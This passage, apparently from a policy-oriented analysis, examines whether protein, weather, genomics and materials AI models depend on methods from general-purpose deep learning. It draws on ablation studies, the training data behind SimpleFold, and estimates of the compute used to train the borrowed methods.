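DeepMind came closest to removing attention in the pair table, where either triangle attention or the attention-free multiplicative update is enough for high accuracy, though using both gives better results. This left open whether attention was worth the extra computation there. Triangle attention runs a separate attention calculation for every amino acid in the protein, whereas the multiplicative update needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly.

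In *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025) removed all attention, both triangle attention and attention along the sequence, from the middle of Boltz-1, an open version of AlphaFold 3. Their version, Pairmixer, keeps the triangle multiplicative update and a small ordinary network that processes each pair of amino acids.

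They trained both designs at three sizes and tested them on 533 structures that differed from the training data. At the largest size both reached an lDDT of 78, and Pairmixer needed 34% less training time. It also matched the original closely on harder tasks:

| Test | Boltz-1 | Pairmixer | Transformer without pair updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules placed within 2 Å | 68% | 67% | Not reported |
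| Acceptable antibody–target complexes (70 tested) | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| RNA structures, lDDT (27 tested) | 58 | 59 | 61 |

Pairmixer cut the prediction time for a complex of 2,048 tokens from about 1,000 seconds to 250. Attention in the middle of the network therefore added a lot of computation but almost no accuracy.

Pairmixer still uses attention in its diffusion module, which Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues left unchanged. That module is a transformer with 24 layers in the largest version. Their result concerns the part of the model that works out which amino acids are close together, not the part that places the atoms.

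They also found that the multiplicative update had learned to behave somewhat like attention. When they randomly dropped pairs of amino acids from the update during prediction, accuracy fell quickly once more than a quarter were gone. Accuracy barely changed when they instead dropped the 75% of pairs with the smallest numbers in the pair table. The network had concentrated its information in a small share of the pairs, many of them linking amino acids far apart in the chain. Structure prediction seems to need some way of picking out a few important long-range connections, and the transformer's formula is one of at least two that work.

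### Removing the parts made for proteins

AlphaFold 2 loses little accuracy without invariant point attention, which compares amino acids by their positions in space, but only if recycling remains. The model then predicts the position of each amino acid directly from the list of numbers that describes it. Removing both invariant point attention and recycling caused the largest loss of accuracy in DeepMind's tests. AlQuraishi concludes that either can correct a rough structure in place of the other. He considers invariant point attention more efficient because it makes eight passes through one small set of weights, while recycling repeats all 48 Evoformer blocks.

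AlQuraishi also writes that removing recycling alone leaves accuracy almost unchanged. A commenter on his post objected that lDDT drops a lot without recycling and much less without invariant point attention. In DeepMind's results, removing recycling does lower accuracy more than removing invariant point attention.

When DeepMind replaced the triangle updates with plain axial attention, a method from image analysis, AlphaFold 2 lost more accuracy than it did without either masked training or recycling. The switch to axial attention also removed the gates and the biases that carry information between the tables, so the loss may not be entirely due to the missing triangle updates.

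Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the newer design by comparing Pairmixer with a transformer that kept attention along the sequence but did not update the pair table in the middle of the network. They adjusted the transformer so that information from the alignment could still reach the diffusion module, which made it a stronger baseline. With equal training time, Pairmixer was more accurate at every size.

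The difference was largest for antibodies, where the transformer predicted about 6 of 70 complexes acceptably and Pairmixer about 16. In the main test, Pairmixer had the better lDDT for 93.7% of the structures, and the better score for 74.7% on a measure that overlays the whole predicted structure on the true one. This fits the purpose of the pair table, which is to get individual distances right.

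RNA was the exception, with the plain transformer slightly ahead. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because there are few RNA structures to train on, but with only 27 test structures, the lead could also be due to chance.

In these two experiments, the operation DeepMind invented for proteins was harder to replace than the attention mechanism borrowed from machine translation. This weakens a simple version of the dependence argument, in which general-purpose research supplies the essential parts and specialists only assemble them.

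### Less data, same design

AlphaFold 2 depends on sequence data in a different way. To measure this, Jumper and colleagues predicted the CASP proteins again, with the same trained models, after removing sequence databases from the search for relatives. Two of these databases, BFD and MGnify, contain metagenomic sequences:

| Databases removed | Average loss in GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
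| Both | 6.1 |

The two databases overlap, so either can largely replace the other. The 6.1-point loss was uneven across proteins. Most hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points, enough to turn an accurate structure prediction into one that shows only the approximate fold.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when a typical position in the protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences in the alignment, and sequences beyond about 100 add little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape at the start, but can refine the details largely without it. For a protein with few known relatives, finding and sequencing more of them could therefore improve the prediction more than a new kind of network layer would.

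Structure predictors also need measured structures, which are scarce. DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code, so Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the model in a form anyone could retrain. Their full version matched the original's accuracy after about 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time, which made it practical to train many copies on smaller sets of proteins.

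Ahdritz and colleagues trained copies of OpenFold on subsets of the data, without self-distillation, so that they could not learn indirectly from the full training set. With 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, 7.6% of the total, OpenFold passed an lDDT of 81 in a short training run. The version trained on all the data peaked at 83 in a longer run. With only 1,000 chains, OpenFold reached 64, slightly above the median of 62 that the first AlphaFold achieved at the 2018 CASP after training on more than 100,000 chains.

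Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new design is 100 times more data-efficient than the old one. The comparison favors OpenFold, because they tested it on ordinary newly released structures, while CASP deliberately picks harder ones. Even if the true factor is much smaller, a better design replaced a large amount of laboratory work.

Variety turned out to matter more than quantity. Ahdritz and colleagues used a standard classification that sorts proteins by the arrangement of their parts, and removed whole categories from the training data. They then tested every copy on the same set of proteins:

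| Training data | lDDT |
|---|---|
| All fold types in the classification | 80.6 |
| Half of the fold types | 78.6 |
| A tenth of the fold types | 67.8 |
| A twentieth of the fold types | 56.7 |
| Only proteins made mostly of helices | 68.9 |
| Only proteins made mostly of sheets | 71.3 |

The copy trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. Helices (coils) and sheets (strands lying side by side) are the two main building blocks of proteins. The last two rows are more surprising, because OpenFold predicted mixtures of both fairly well after training almost entirely on one. Ahdritz and colleagues infer that it learns from small local patterns rather than from whole folds.

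These results support the dependence argument's assumption that narrow models benefit from new methods as well as new data. The archive held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote, so a design that learns from a few thousand examples could save decades of measurement. But OpenFold copies the whole of AlphaFold 2, so retraining it cannot show how much attention and the triangle updates each contribute. The number of training structures also understates the information OpenFold had, because it still received full alignments, from which older statistical programs could work out contacts without any measured structures. No one has tested whether the design could learn from so few structures for molecules without such evolutionary evidence.

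### SimpleFold and its borrowed training data

If specialised design mainly saves data, a model with enough data might do without it. In September 2025, researchers at Apple tried this with *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which leaves out the alignment, the pair table, the triangle updates and all built-in geometry. Its largest version has 3 billion parameters and consists of standard transformer blocks like those in recent image generators.

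SimpleFold uses a protein's sequence the way an image generator uses a written prompt. The language model ESM-2 turns the sequence into lists of numbers, and transformer blocks then use flow matching to move randomly placed atoms towards a finished structure. Like AlphaFold 3, SimpleFold is trained on randomly rotated structures instead of having symmetry built in.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 183 proteins from CAMEO and on 70 harder ones from the 2020 CASP. The figures are averages, and the lDDT here covers all atoms:

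| Model | CAMEO, GDT | CAMEO, lDDT | CASP14, GDT | CASP14, lDDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| ESMFold | 82.6 | 79.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 80.2 | 77.3 | 63.9 | 66.6 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 74.6 | 72.1 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

SimpleFold comes within about 5% of AlphaFold 2 on the easier proteins but trails it by 14 GDT points on the CASP proteins. Only AlphaFold 2 used alignments, so the 14-point gap does not isolate the effect of the transformer blocks.

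ESMFold is a fairer comparison because, like SimpleFold, it encodes sequences with ESM-2 and needs no alignment, but it has the triangle operations that SimpleFold lacks. Their scores are close. SimpleFold has the higher average GDT on the CASP proteins, while ESMFold has the higher median (71.1 against 70.3) and is ahead on CAMEO. Increasing SimpleFold's size helped most on the hard proteins, where the largest model scored more than 12 GDT points higher than the smallest.

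The main objection is that SimpleFold learned mostly from other models' predictions. Its largest version trained on about 9 million structures, of which laboratories had measured only about 160,000, or less than 2%. The rest were confident predictions made by AlphaFold 2, from the AlphaFold database, and by ESMFold, from Meta's atlas of metagenomic proteins. ESMFold had itself trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions. Even in the final stage of training, for which Wang and colleagues kept only the best data, AlphaFold 2's predictions outnumbered measured structures by about 270,000 to 160,000.

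SimpleFold may therefore depend on the triangle updates indirectly, through its training data. AlphaFold 2 relied on these updates to produce distances that fit together in space. A network trained on millions of its finished structures can learn the pattern from examples in which the distances already fit. If so, SimpleFold copies the behaviour of a specialised model and could not have been built before it.

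Wang and colleagues' own experiments give the objection some support. The team trained a 700-million-parameter version of their model on four data sets. The first contained only measured structures, and each later set added more structures predicted by specialised models. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of structures, whereas AlphaFold 2's design reaches high accuracy on measured structures alone. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because each step added both more examples and more of the specialised models' output. Separating the two effects would take millions of measured structures, far more than the archive holds.

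But ESMFold also trained mostly on distilled structure predictions and had the specialised layers, so distilled data cannot explain the near-tie with it. Once those predictions existed, the specialised layers added little benefit for single proteins.

SimpleFold also did better than a simple imitator might on proteins that switch between two shapes, one with a molecule bound and one without. On a score from 0 to 1 for covering both shapes, it averaged 0.893, compared with 0.864 for AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained with flow matching. On proteins that change their fold more drastically, the two models scored almost the same, with 0.734 for SimpleFold and 0.730 for AlphaFlow.

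SimpleFold also uses some protein knowledge. Its training includes a penalty, modelled on the lDDT score, for wrong distances between neighbouring atoms. The network groups atoms by amino acid, and a rule-based chemistry program supplies a standard local shape for each amino acid. Wang and colleagues concentrated training on nearly finished structures because the side chains of amino acids need finer detail than the backbone.

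SimpleFold's results seem to contradict those of Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues, whose transformer without pair updates fell well behind. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues predicted complexes of several molecules, including antibodies, rather than single proteins. Their transformer had no protein language model to prepare its input and trained on far fewer predicted structures. Most plausibly, general-purpose blocks can replace protein-specific ones where data are abundant, but specialised design still helps where they are less plentiful.

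The order of events therefore matters to the dependence argument. General-purpose methods can now handle most of the prediction in a field that already has an accurate specialised model to generate training data. A field without such a model, such as RNA structure, can't get training data this way.

### Parts tested inside a finished design

Rothman compares ablation to a classic method in neuroscience, in which researchers remove part of a brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. He writes that the parts of AlphaFold 2 contribute "in a way that largely sums up to the whole". Invariant point attention and recycling are a clear exception, because each looks fairly unimportant while the other is present, so testing them only one at a time would have greatly underestimated their combined effect.

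Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. DeepMind chose the sizes, training schedule and other settings of AlphaFold 2 with all its parts in place. A version with one part removed keeps those settings. It might recover some of its lost accuracy with months of tuning, but researchers rarely do this for a model they expect to discard.

Some differences between training runs are due to chance. Ahdritz and colleagues trained OpenFold five times with the original procedure. Two runs improved quickly, two improved only much later, and one never did. In other runs that stalled, the lDDT stayed between 30 and 35 for thousands of steps before jumping above 80. A researcher who had removed a part of the model and stopped such a run early would have blamed the missing part for the low score. After a small change to how training handles large errors, all 15 runs improved quickly.

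The most serious limit of ablations as evidence about dependence is that they start from a finished design. They can show whether AlphaFold 2 needs a part today, but not whether its designers could have reached AlphaFold 2 without that part. For example, triangle multiplication works without triangle attention in Pairmixer, but Jumper and colleagues originally developed it as a replacement for triangle attention, and had a working attention-based version to improve on. Someone who had never heard of attention might still have thought of the multiplicative update, perhaps from the geometry of triangles alone, but no retraining experiment can show whether that would have happened.

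Independent designs run into the same difficulty. After DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 CASP, David Baker's group at the University of Washington tried different combinations of its main ideas and built RoseTTAFold. Rothman describes its accuracy as approaching AlphaFold 2's, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it averaged a GDT of 56 on the CASP proteins, compared with 74 for its 2023 successor and 78 for AlphaFold 2. Baker's group showed that more than one arrangement of the parts can work, but they already knew that the problem was solvable and roughly which ideas had solved it.

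A promising part can also do badly if it is tested too early. Early in its development, AlphaFold 2 was still less accurate than its predecessor, so a comparison then would have favoured the old convolutional network.

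## Evidence from other sciences: weather, genomes and materials

Proteins could be a special case. A protein sequence resembles text and a contact map resembles a picture, so methods built for text and pictures were easy to adapt. Weather forecasting is a harder test of whether borrowing from general-purpose deep learning is common across the sciences, because the atmosphere is neither text nor a picture and physicists already knew how to simulate it.

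Conventional forecasting programs run on supercomputers, dividing the atmosphere into a grid and solving equations for the movement of air and heat. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the strongest of them. Its HRES system makes one detailed forecast, and its ENS system makes 50 slightly different ones to show the range of possible weather. Neural forecasting models learn mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics simulation. They depend on this dataset, produced by meteorologists, much as AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank. They also usually start each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions.

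### Forecasting with borrowed networks

Huawei's Pangu-Weather uses a type of network first developed for translation and later adapted for image recognition. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, call computer vision the field most similar to weather forecasting, because both work on large grids of numbers. They started from the Swin transformer, an image network that reduces computation by applying attention only within small windows, and used the same attention formula as AlphaFold 2, including the bias B.

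In the Swin transformer, the bias B depends only on how far apart two patches of the picture are, because an object looks much the same anywhere in a photograph. On a weather map, however, grid cells get narrower towards the poles, and wind and temperature vary with latitude and height. Bi and colleagues therefore used separate learned biases for different latitudes and heights. This gave the first block about 527 times as many bias parameters, but the network trained faster. They also treated height as a third dimension and trained four models, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead respectively. A seven-day forecast then takes seven runs of the 24-hour model instead of 28 runs of the 6-hour one, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

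A standard test of a weather model is how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level. Pangu-Weather's typical error five days ahead was about 30 metres, compared with 34 metres for ECMWF's system.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses a *graph network*, which works on points joined by links instead of on a grid. Its basic operation is *message passing*:

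mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers that describes point i, and eᵢⱼ describes its link to a neighbour j. A small learned network M computes a message along each link. Another small network U uses the sum of the messages arriving at point i to update hᵢ.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) took this design from earlier networks that had learned to simulate fluids and other physical systems. Lam and colleagues considered a standard transformer impractical because it would compare every pair among more than a million grid points. They covered the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points. Neighbouring points are about 120 km apart, so 16 rounds of messages along the shortest links would cross only about 1,900 km. They added longer links from six coarser meshes, spanning up to about 7,000 km, so that distant weather systems can affect each other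 within a few rounds.

GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast time. It also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Bi and colleagues had reported. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which type of network is better, but a method with roots in physical simulation performed at least as well as one from language and vision.

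GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so it blurs uncertain forecasts into an average, for the same reason that a denoising network places an atom between its two possible positions. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, avoids this by using diffusion. It takes its noise schedule, scaling and weighting from a paper on image generation that Karras and colleagues had published a year and a half earlier, and which AlphaFold 3 also relied on. GenCast adapts the noise to a sphere and generates the change in the weather over the next 12 hours, using a transformer in which each point on the mesh attends to its neighbours. Different starting noise gives a different but sharp forecast. GenCast beat ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

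### Physics and forecasters' own methods

A forecasting model can also combine a neural network with a conventional solver for the physical equations, as NeuralGCM does in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023). The solver handles winds and other large-scale motion. The network processes one vertical column of air at a time, estimating the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the grid. The network is a plain one with residual connections and no attention.

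In earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network separately and then inserted it into the simulation, where it could become unstable or drift. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the solver in JAX, a general software library that can trace how each weight affects the result of a long calculation. This let them train the network with the solver running, using errors in forecasts up to five days long. As with AlphaFold 2, the main technique they borrowed from general deep learning was end-to-end training.

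NeuralGCM's ensemble had lower errors than ENS for almost all variables, heights and forecast times. It used neither diffusion nor a transformer, so neither was necessary to match conventional ensembles. Price and colleagues object that its ensemble grid is too coarse for everyday forecasting and that the model would be hard to scale up.

NeuralGCM's ensemble also learned from a measure that forecasters already used to grade ensembles, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). Google DeepMind later used the same score to replace diffusion. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, had their network make two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each training example and compared them with the real outcome y:

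score = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2

A lower score is better. The first part penalises errors, and the second rewards forecasts for differing from each other. Suppose the wind turns out to be 30 metres per second:

| Two forecasts | Average error | Half the difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 28 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 24 and 34 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 and 58 | 24 | 4 | 20 |

The identical forecasts are each closer to the true value than the pair on either side of it, but they score worse because they show no uncertainty. Spreading forecasts as widely as possible doesn't give the best score either, because it would sometimes produce a pair like the last one, with both forecasts far off on the same side. On average, a model scores best when the spread of its forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

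The score evaluates the forecast at each location separately, so it does not directly reward consistency across locations. Alet and colleagues addressed this by feeding the same 32 random numbers into every layer at every location. Each draw changes the forecast everywhere at once, and the new model produced realistic weather patterns without being trained on them directly. It computes each forecast step in one pass instead of refining it repeatedly, and produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast.

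It became the basis of Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that this model beat GenCast on 99.8% of general weather targets, with errors 7.3% lower on average. This does not prove that the forecasters' score is better than diffusion, because the new system is also larger. It combines four networks with about 180 million parameters each, whereas GenCast has 57 million in total. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) recommends comparing the two kinds of training with matched designs and computing budgets.

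Google DeepMind kept most of GenCast's network in WeatherNext Cyclones, including its graph transformer. The random numbers enter through layers that GenCast had used to supply the network with its input's noise level. Image and audio generators had used the same kind of layer to control style. The change shows that a field can move beyond one borrowed method while continuing to use others.

For hurricanes, the team added records of nearly 5,000 past storms and taught the network to predict a storm's position, wind speed and size directly. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the network's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Alet and colleagues tested the additions separately. Training on storm records slightly improved position forecasts five to seven days ahead but barely changed strength forecasts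 when the team read the storms off the general weather maps. Reading the storms from the direct outputs consistently improved strength forecasts.

Those gains came from knowing that ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's strongest winds, so a model that learns only from it will underestimate them. Alet and colleagues also greatly improved GenCast's strength forecasts by estimating wind from central pressure with an existing meteorological formula. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a similarly modest approach, in which a second model learns the typical errors of ECMWF's own neural forecasts and corrects them. On storms from 2025, the corrected forecasts performed about as well as the leading systems.

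Results from live forecasting support the claims about WeatherNext Cyclones' storm tracks. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that Google DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate of any public model's in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to early September 2026. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center who also co-wrote the hurricane paper. Google has since released a newer general weather model, described in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

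### Genomes and new materials

DNA resembles text more than weather does, but DNA sequences are much longer than most texts. Each attention layer would need a trillion comparisons to compare every pair of letters in a stretch of a million. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, reduces this computation with StripedHyena 2, a design that replaces most attention layers with convolutions, some of them very long. StripedHyena 2 builds on Hyena, a design proposed in 2023 for language models that could process longer texts.

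Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of DNA, much as the model behind a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Its architecture is an alternative to the transformer that also came from general deep learning research. Its developers treated each DNA letter as a separate token and assembled a training set of about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life. In a test on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, the model distinguished harmless from harmful mutations with more than 90% accuracy, according to the Arc Institute.

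Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, also from 2025, predicts what a stretch of DNA does, such as how active its genes are in different tissues. Convolutional layers detect short patterns in a sequence of up to a million letters, and transformer layers combine information from distant parts of it. The model is specialised mainly in its outputs, which correspond to thousands of laboratory measurements, including how cells cut and rejoin RNA. At launch, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations.

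In materials science, Microsoft's MatterGen uses diffusion to propose new crystals. A crystal is a small box of atoms that repeats in every direction, so MatterGen's developers had to define suitable noise for the shape of the box, the positions of the atoms and the choice of elements. For example, an atom that drifts out of one side of the box has to re-enter on the opposite side. Microsoft reported in 2025 that MatterGen's crystals were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier generative models. A laboratory made one of the crystals and found that its stiffness was within 20% of the target.

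### Methods that began in science

Some of the methods in these models started with scientific problems. Justin Gilmer and colleagues set out message passing as a general framework in 2017, while working on how to predict the properties of small molecules. They represented each molecule as a graph, with atoms as the points and chemical bonds among the links. Their model predicted 11 of 13 properties to within the accuracy that chemists usually aim for. They also showed that several existing graph networks were versions of the same operation. Most of them worked at Google, so message passing is a case of researchers in general-purpose deep learning learning from a chemistry problem.

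Networks with built-in symmetry, like AlphaFold 2's structure module, also have a mixed history. In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling published an influential design for images. Researchers working on molecules and physics then extended the idea to rotations in three dimensions, where symmetry matters more because when a molecule turns, its energy must stay the same and the forces on its atoms must turn with it.

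This is especially useful for *interatomic potentials*, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each one, so that a computer can simulate how they move. Their training examples come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are slow. NequIP, which Simon Batzner and colleagues published in 2022, combined message passing with three-dimensional symmetry and outperformed earlier models while using up to a thousand times less training data. The scientists' contribution was to greatly reduce the data needed, much as AlphaFold 2's design did.

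General-purpose AI uses some of these ideas more than others. Diffusion, which began with an idea from physics, became a standard method for generating images and video. Graph networks are used to recommend products and estimate travel times, but chatbots do not depend on them. Lam and colleagues do note that a transformer works much like a graph network when it limits which elements attend to each other. Three-dimensional symmetry, which even AlphaFold 3 dropped, has had little use in language models because a sentence has no orientation in space.

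The dependence argument's first premise therefore holds outside proteins, but the sciences also contribute methods of their own. Forecasters and chemists could keep developing message passing, symmetric networks and their own training scores if work on chatbots stopped. It is less clear whether they could do so as quickly, because much of this work took place inside Google, where general-purpose and scientific researchers share methods and sometimes projects.

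### Measuring the exchange

Individual histories can't show how much AI and other fields draw on each other overall, but citation counts cover far more papers. In 2019 Morgan Frank and colleagues used Microsoft's academic database to trace references between AI and other fields since 1950. They found that early AI papers drew heavily on fields such as philosophy, while modern ones cite mostly mathematics and computer science. Other fields, including the social sciences, had not increased their references to AI in proportion to its growing output.

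That study measures the direction of citations, which can differ from the direction of borrowing. A paper may cite the transformer because its model uses attention or only because its introduction mentions chatbots, and papers may use a standard method without citing it. The study also predates AlphaFold 2 and every weather model described here. A better measure would record which methods each scientific model uses and where those methods first appeared.

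The choice of cases also favours the dependence argument. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and MatterGen are well known because they worked, and researchers seldom publish a borrowed method that failed. A few disappointments appear as baselines in other papers. FourCastNet, an earlier neural forecasting model, had an error of 484.5 on the five-day test above, far worse than ECMWF's 333.7, and averaging 100 of its forecasts only lowered this to 462.5. These cases show that borrowing can work in very different sciences, but to estimate how often it works, researchers would have to count every attempt in a field, including those that lost to an older method.

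## Evidence from compute records: how large the experiments behind the borrowed methods were

Many proposals for a halt would limit the computation used to train a model. Whether such a limit would have blocked the methods that protein and weather models borrowed depends on how large the original experiments were. Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that training the largest general-purpose systems of 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Many papers don't report the total computation their experiments used, so most figures below are estimates.

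### Counting the operations

One way to estimate a total is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran and by the speed of each chip. Vaswani and colleagues did this for the transformer. They trained the larger version on eight graphics processors for 3.5 days, or 302,400 seconds, and assumed that each processor performed 9.5 trillion operations per second:

8 × 302,400 × 9.5 × 10^12 = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

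The speed is the least reliable figure in this calculation because it is close to those processors' maximum, and in practice they are idle part of the time until data arrives. The share of the maximum speed that they reach is called their *utilisation*.

The total can also come from the design of the network. *OCCAM* (2026), which presents a model for single-cell biology, uses this method and points out that adding chips changes the training time but not the number of operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the prediction, and about four go into correcting the weights. The larger transformer had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps. Each step used about 25,000 tokens in the source language and as many in the target language, and roughly half of the parameters processed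 each language:

6 × 213 million × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 1 × 10^19 FLOP

The two results agree if utilisation was about 40%. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the experiments compared here differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image and up to 600,000 training steps of 256 images for residual networks, which comes to about 10^19 FLOP. As a check, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a deeper version took about three weeks on eight graphics processors, which could have performed at most roughly 10^20 FLOP in that time.

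*BERT* (2018) reports training the larger model for four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. That is about 3 × 10^20 FLOP when estimated from chip time, but about 1 × 10^20 when estimated from the number of tokens, since nine tenths of the training steps used short passages. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), which introduced the method behind AlphaFold 2's self-distillation, reports six days of training on 2,048 TPU cores.

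The table also includes the 2020 diffusion study by Ho and colleagues and the 2022 study by Karras and colleagues. Estimates based on chips assume 30% utilisation.

| Model | Hardware and time | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Borrowed methods** | | | |
| Residual network, 152 layers (2015) | Not stated | 1 × 10^19 | Estimate from design |
| Transformer, larger version (2017) | 8 GPUs, 3.5 days | 2.3 × 10^19 | Stated in the paper |
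| BERT, larger version (2018) | 64 TPU chips, 4 days | 1–3 × 10^20 | Estimate from chips and design |
| Noisy student, largest version (2019) | 2,048 TPU cores, 6 days | 2 × 10^22 | Estimate from chips |
| Diffusion, 32 × 32 images (2020) | 8 TPU cores, 10.6 hours | 6 × 10^18 | Estimate from chips |
| Karras study, 32 × 32 images (2022) | 8 GPUs | 1 × 10^19 | Estimate from design |
| Karras study, 64 × 64 ImageNet images (2022) | 32 GPUs | 8 × 10^20 | Estimate from a later model's cost per image |
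| **Protein models** | | | |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 128 TPU cores, about 11 days | 2 × 10^21 | Estimate from chips |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | 256 GPUs, about 20 days | 4 × 10^22 | Estimate from chips |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters (2022) | | 4 × 10^21 | Estimate from design |
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters (2022) | | 8 × 10^22 | Estimate from design |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | | 1 × 10^24 | Stated by the developer |

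The residual network, the transformer and the first good diffusion model each took about 1% or less of AlphaFold 2's training compute. The larger BERT took about a tenth, and the largest model in the Karras study about a third. None of these methods needed an experiment that used nearly as much compute as training a frontier general-purpose system.

A law capping every training run at 10^22 FLOP, at least a thousand times less than the frontier training runs of 2025, would have blocked AlphaFold 3, the largest ESM-2 and the largest ESM3. Of the borrowed methods in the table, it would have blocked only the largest version of noisy student. A strict limit on training would therefore have blocked these protein models before it blocked most of the research they drew on.

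Noisy student is the exception, and it took more compute in total than the table suggests, because the final network came after several rounds in which each trained model taught the next. But the method was also tested on smaller networks. The largest network took about five times as long to train as the next one down, EfficientNet-B7, which suggests that EfficientNet-B7 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. AlphaFold 2 also reaches high accuracy without self-distillation, so it could have done without this method more easily than most of the others.

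Refining diffusion models still took fairly little compute. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023), a follow-up to the Karras study, reports training compute of 0.29 to 1.63 × 10^21 FLOP for its main models, each trained on 32 graphics processors in about 3 to 10 days. Universities could also repeat some of the larger experiments. Lin, Li and Pekhimenko (2020), in *Multi-node Bert-pretraining*, trained BERT in 12 days on an academic-sized cluster.

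### Gains that grow with scale

A method that works in a small experiment can help much more in a large one. Researchers measure how much it helps with the *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same accuracy, the new method has a gain of 10.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold a year. The halving time could be as short as 5 months or as long as 14. Their central estimate was that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. This approach compares models that differ in many ways at once, and it assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

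Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small language models with and without particular improvements. The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of 22,000-fold over the period. In small models, the improvements they tested together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the gains from separate tests would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

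They then compared transformers with *LSTMs*, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute:

| Comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Easier target, measured | 7.9 |
| Harder target, measured | 29 |
| Typical compute of 2017, extrapolated | 77 |
| Typical compute of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), extrapolated | 352 |

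The last figure is for an early version of the transformer. A little algebra shows how such growth arises. Suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove shrinks with compute C in proportion to C^−α for the old method and C^−β for the new one. The gain is then proportional to

C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 80% of β, the exponent is 0.2, and every 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10.

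Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements together produced a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose value grows with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 was about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

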